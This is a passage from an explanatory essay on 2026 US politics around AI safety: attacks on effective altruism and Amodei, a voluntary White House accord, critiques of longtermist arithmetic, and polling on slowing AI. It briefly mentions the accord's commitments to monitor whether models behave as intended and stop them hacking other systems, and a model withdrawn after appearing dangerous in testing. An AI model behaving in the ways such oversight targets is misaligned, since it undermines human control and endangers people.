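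The family and financial ties are real, but the memo has less evidence about what the Amodeis believe. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she does not identify with the term, and her brother Dario has told interviewers he is not a member. Curi and Caputo's sources also said that one reason for choosing him was that Trump's allies saw his politics as an easy target, which has little to do with philosophy. A second hostile brief reached the White House before he dined with Trump on 27 September. Curi (2026), in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*, describes it as mostly about loyalty, with complaints about his Democratic ties and his past attacks on the president.

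In a more thoughtful attack posted on X that month, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, Yáñez-Richards of the Spanish news agency EFE reports. Sankar wrote that both the old revolutionary vanguard and the new one claim special knowledge, the old of where history was bound to go and the new of humanity's probable future, and that both conclude an enlightened few must restrict everyone else for their own good.

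### Trump accepts some guardrails

Trump's own staff disagreed about how much oversight AI needed. The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes almost daily meetings at which chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials discussed the lack of safeguards. In May, Sacks had called Trump and talked him out of an executive order that would have tightened oversight of new models. Wiles and Bessent later got Trump to sign a weaker one. He also decided against an industry-funded regulator, on the advice of Musk, Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

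On 29 September Trump presented a voluntary agreement instead, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signers as Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Amodei. Amodei signed five days after Axios revealed the memo about him. The companies promise to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to stop them from accidentally hacking into other systems. At each company, an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator both check those controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the results.

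Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally" binding. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" one day, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reports that when Trump was asked why the rules were not tougher, he replied that the chief executives "love" America.

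Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In October he posted that the White House considers anyone who still uses the old term "THE ENEMY", according to Salon's *Tech leaders embrace Trump's "super intelligence" as he calls critics "the enemy"* (2026). That month he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, which the Washington Examiner calls the "Super Intelligence Force". Mowshowitz, who wants much stricter safety rules than Trump does, called Clayton an excellent choice.

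Reuters reported that Trump said in early November "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. In two months he had gone from denying the danger to agreeing that someone should manage it, but he had not accepted a law that could hold back a model.

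### The arithmetic, the ethics and the people

Some critics that autumn rejected ranking AI danger above growth. Others attacked the moral theory behind the ranking, or the people who accept it. Only the first objection is directly about how fast AI should be developed, because a critic could be right about the ethics and the people and still be wrong about the danger.

The administration's main argument against putting AI danger ahead of near-term productivity was that a slowdown would help China. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", Trump said when he signed the accord, and he doubted there would be a second place. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, adds that officials feared for the stock market, which AI shares have lifted. Both harms could be large. But the argument about China applies mainly to a slowdown that China does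 not join, and Trump had just rejected an attempt to arrange a global one. He may have expected China to cheat, although Amodei proposes agreements only as far as governments can verify them.

DataRepublican, a right-wing writer on Substack who maps the funding of non-profit groups, attacked effective altruists' arithmetic, arguing that nobody can meaningfully calculate the value of the future and that a clever person can always think up a story that ends in extinction. Once extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, DataRepublican argued, any chance above zero outweighs everything else, so effective altruists never have to show how AI would kill anyone. DataRepublican calls this kind of reasoning the "pretense of knowledge", the economist Friedrich Hayek's phrase for planners who think they can compute what a whole society needs.

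This is a fair description of fanaticism, which 80,000 Hours and Greaves and MacAskill admit they cannot fully answer. But it doesn't fit the usual case about AI well, because the estimates of the risk run from a few percent to 25% and people argue at length about how a disaster would happen. The essay also says that the catastrophes people have feared, from overpopulation to nuclear war, have never come and never will, which is a forecast about the whole future and more confident than Ord's.

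DataRepublican's own example shows that caution about catastrophes is not unique to effective altruists. In the example, research on making viruses more dangerous has a 70% chance of preventing the next swine flu and a 1% chance of releasing a virus that kills 10 million people. DataRepublican expects many conservatives to reject the research after COVID-19. The expected loss is 0.01 × 10 million, or 100,000 deaths, so the research saves lives on average if the flu would kill more than about 143,000 people. American officials estimate that the 2009 swine flu killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, so rejecting the research is more cautious than expected value requires.

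Critics of effective altruism's moral theory came from both left and right. Pirate Wires' *misanthropic altruism* (July 2026) objects that effective altruists treat a parent's special love for a child as a defect of evolution. Dossier, a conservative site, says effective altruists put utility above family, God, country and truth. The New Republic, a left-wing magazine, says their theory encourages deference to a chosen elite, excuses concentrated wealth and gives too little weight to people's control over their own lives.

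To illustrate the problem, The New Republic describes a charity that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners find work. The magazine says the same money could buy bednets that save as many as eight children, so a strict effective altruist would call the charity harmful. On GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 per life, the number is nearer two, but the objection still holds. People have duties to their neighbours that counting lives leaves out, and many readers will think so however many bednets the money could buy.

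None of this helps a government decide what to do about AI. A parent who cares far more about one child than about a million strangers still has a reason to fear a machine that might kill that child. A strict utilitarian might want AI sooner if haste did not make extinction more likely, as Bostrom's 2003 argument shows. Dossier's charge about lying is more relevant, because the public depends on experts to describe the danger honestly. The site cites Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud and a campaigner who registered as a Republican to make AI risk a bipartisan cause. Bankman-Fried is a serious example of what someone who admired the movement's principles could do. The campaigner is a weak example of deception, because he announced his reason publicly.

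Personal attacks were the easiest to make. A 2024 survey that Forlini cites found that effective altruists were 70% left-leaning, about 69% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32. The memo about Amodei quoted some of Singer's most controversial opinions on other subjects. Singer complains that it gave no evidence that these opinions had influenced the movement. Peter Thiel, who once gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, has called AI's critics "the Antichrist", which Salon takes to mean a force that imposes one world government and stifles technology. Mowshowitz thinks such attacks were meant to make AI safety a partisan issue, and Forlini sees them as a way to discredit public worry before it becomes law.

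Some questions about people are legitimate, though, especially about money. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traces Humans First, a campaign about AI aimed at Trump's supporters, to a project of the Center for AI Safety that had early funding from Open Philanthropy. A conservative who joined the campaign might want to know that. But the funding doesn't show that the members' fears are insincere, or that the donors could have created them from nothing.

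### The Economist's objections

The Economist made a stronger case in an October leader, also published by Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. It dismisses most of the administration's attacks as too crude. It accepts that AI is dangerous and is impressed by how well effective altruists predicted its rapid progress. It notes that on 28 September OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model because the model appeared too dangerous in testing. But it makes several objections that would matter even if the danger is real.

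One objection is that the margins of error are too wide for the arithmetic. Nobody can weigh the interests of billions of living people, let alone the unknown number who may live later, when discount rates and technological progress are also uncertain. This is a good reason to distrust the long rows of zeros in Greaves and MacAskill's table, but a weaker reason to ignore the danger. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10% should work with the average, 3.7%, so a person can be unsure of the risk and still be quite worried.

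Wide margins of error weaken the case for a proposal more when it could either raise or lower the risk. If a year's delay is as likely to raise the risk by one percentage point as to lower it by one, the expected reduction in risk is zero, and the delay still postpones better medicine by a year. Effective altruists who want slower AI therefore need evidence that slowing it down makes it safer, as well as evidence that AI is dangerous.

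The Economist also complains that extinction is so terrible that even a small chance of it outweighs the needs of people alive today. How far that is true depends on whose lives count. If only the eight billion people now alive matter, then even on the generous assumption that AI would end all deaths, removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would justify delaying AI by only 68 minutes. In Bostrom's billion-year future, the same reduction would justify a delay of 1,000 years. The objection is therefore strong against longtermists who act on minute probabilities, but it has little force against someone who puts the risk at 10% and cares about people alive today.

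The most serious objection concerns power. The Economist fears that effective altruists in Silicon Valley will come to control AI and that many of them believe only they can be trusted with it. Someone who claims to act for all humanity, including trillions of people who cannot answer back, may stop listening to those who disagree. The editorial argues that a small group of people could pursue one wrong goal with great skill, just as effective altruists worry a machine will.

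Sankar had made a cruder version of this argument. But it counts against building AI privately at least as much as against slowing it, because the power comes from running the companies that make the strongest models. The usual remedy is law, which voters can change. Trump instead left the companies to check themselves under an accord that nobody can enforce, and he dropped an industry-funded regulator after hearing from three executives whose companies it would affect. The objection to power held by a self-appointed few applies to these decisions too.

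### What Singer and Robinson reply

Singer at first thought the Pentagon's slogan was satire, because the same administration had created a Department of Government Efficiency. He mainly replies that officials have misunderstood a movement that aims to save lives and reduce suffering. He quotes GiveWell's figures, which show that donors have given more than $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends and that this money will save over 340,000 lives, or one for about every $7,600.

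He is also a critic of the movement's turn to AI. He writes that he has never been an AI doomer and has often objected to what he considers excessive attention to extinction. But he thinks the danger is no longer distant, and that even an AI disaster short of extinction could be extremely bad. This argument depends on harm to people now alive, so it avoids the problem of relying on tiny probabilities and trillions of future people, but it does not address the worry about power.

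Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism gave a gentler reply in November. Khaleej Times reports that he told AFP the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them in good faith, and that its members should explain better how they handle hard trade-offs. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader, even if its story sometimes goes untold. The lack of a leader makes a central plot less likely, but it also means nobody has the authority to stop a few rich donors or well-placed employees when they misuse their influence.

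### What effective altruists favour and fund

Nobody seems to have published a survey asking effective altruists whether they want AI paused or slowed, which would help to test the label. The nearest evidence concerns their priorities. Singer cites the 2024 survey, in which 61% of about 1,850 respondents would have put the movement's resources into reducing the present suffering of people and animals, and 35% leaned towards long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He adds that concern about AI has grown a great deal since, so these figures probably understate it now. But Belrose's arguments on the movement's forum show that it is at least coherent to rank AI danger first and oppose a pause.

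Global health also still gets more money than AI, according to Robinson, though he gave AFP no dollar figures. The Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's "America First" politics, counted $5.9 billion of spending linked to the movement over six years, according to the Washington Examiner. Its total includes non-profit grantmaking and left-of-centre political causes. Weiss-Blatt estimated a little over $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI. The two counts cover different years and organisations, but the larger one clearly doesn't measure what effective altruists have spent on slowing AI.

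Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, also funds efforts to speed up other technology. In March 2025 it announced a $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund to raise economic growth and accelerate scientific progress, which suggests that it does not want to slow technology as a whole.

Some people from the same circles want AI itself to advance faster. Matthew Barnett, who argued against a pause on the movement's forum in 2023, founded a start-up called Mechanize in April 2025 with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. Mechanize aims to automate all work, and it builds simulated workplaces where AI models practise office jobs. Writing for the forum or working for a grantee does not make someone an effective altruist, and the founders may well reject the name. But their example shows that someone can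 know the movement's arguments about AI thoroughly and still conclude that it should advance faster.

### Which kinds of slowing down fit

The label "decelerationist" does not fit effective altruism if it means opposition to economic growth in general. Effective altruists have funded vaccines and research on economic growth, and they object that people in poor countries have too little. Individual members may favour degrowth, but the movement's main arguments do not require it.

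The label also doesn't fit if it means slowing all AI, including models already on sale. Rodriguez and the Future of Life Institute, for instance, would leave current products alone. The people who come closest to wanting a general slowdown are mostly outside the movement. Texas Public Radio reports that Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence as well as an immediate pause, and many protesters want to stop the data centres that run today's chatbots. A long worldwide cut in computing power would also slow all AI, and some people who worry about extinction have suggested a temporary cut as an emergency measure.

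The decelerationist label fits effective altruists best on frontier AI. For most of the movement's history it would have been wrong even there, because Grace found in 2022 that people worried about AI mostly treated a slowdown as taboo. In 2023 some contributors to the forum campaigned for a pause while others wrote against one. By October 2026 The Economist was reporting that leading effective altruists want to slow AI's development, while accepting that it may be hugely beneficial. Calling them decelerationists about frontier AI is now reasonably accurate, as long as the word doesn't imply that they want a permanent slowdown. A few want a halt with no end date, including Yudkowsky if he counts as an effective altruist. Most of the proposals since July would let development continue once it is safer.

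The decelerationist label is hardest to judge when people support rules that may cause delay. Groups funded by the movement have supported such rules at least since SB 1047 in 2024. But the White House accord asks companies to hire outside auditors, which SB 53 does not. Its signers include Huang and Zuckerberg, who had both argued for less government scrutiny. Unlike a legal requirement, the accord carries no penalty for companies that ignore it. Still, if supporting audits makes someone a decelerationist, the label has also applied to Trump since 29 September. A more useful test is whether a rule's backers would be content for a well-prepared company to pass the audit and continue at full speed.

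The label also leaves out what effective altruists have done to speed AI up. The Economist says that by helping to start OpenAI and Anthropic, they have probably accelerated progress through competition. Until recently, someone who judged the movement only by its effects might have called it accelerationist.

### Two-thirds of Americans want slower AI

Many Americans want AI development to slow down. Singer cites an Ipsos poll, published in March 2026, in which 66% of American adults agreed that it should. In a September Politico poll that Forlini quotes, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Forlini suggests that hostility to AI grew after the administration began its campaign, but one poll cannot establish that, and the campaign cannot explain the Ipsos result, which came half a year earlier.

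Such polls are a rough guide, because respondents can agree that AI should slow down without giving anything up, and few who agree have chosen between a six-month pause, a speed limit and an audit. Voters also rank AI low among their concerns, whereas many effective altruists would put it first. The movement therefore stands out more for how much it would give up to slow AI down, and for its longtermists' concern for future generations, than for wanting a slowdown.

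Support for restraint also crosses party lines, which Trump does not acknowledge when he attacks a left-leaning movement. Amy Kremer, who founded Women for Trump, told protesters against a data centre in West Virginia that conservatives could push back against the president on AI, according to The Irish Times. Tony Fabrizio, Trump's pollster, warned Republican candidates that "unqualified support for building more AI data centres is a losing position".
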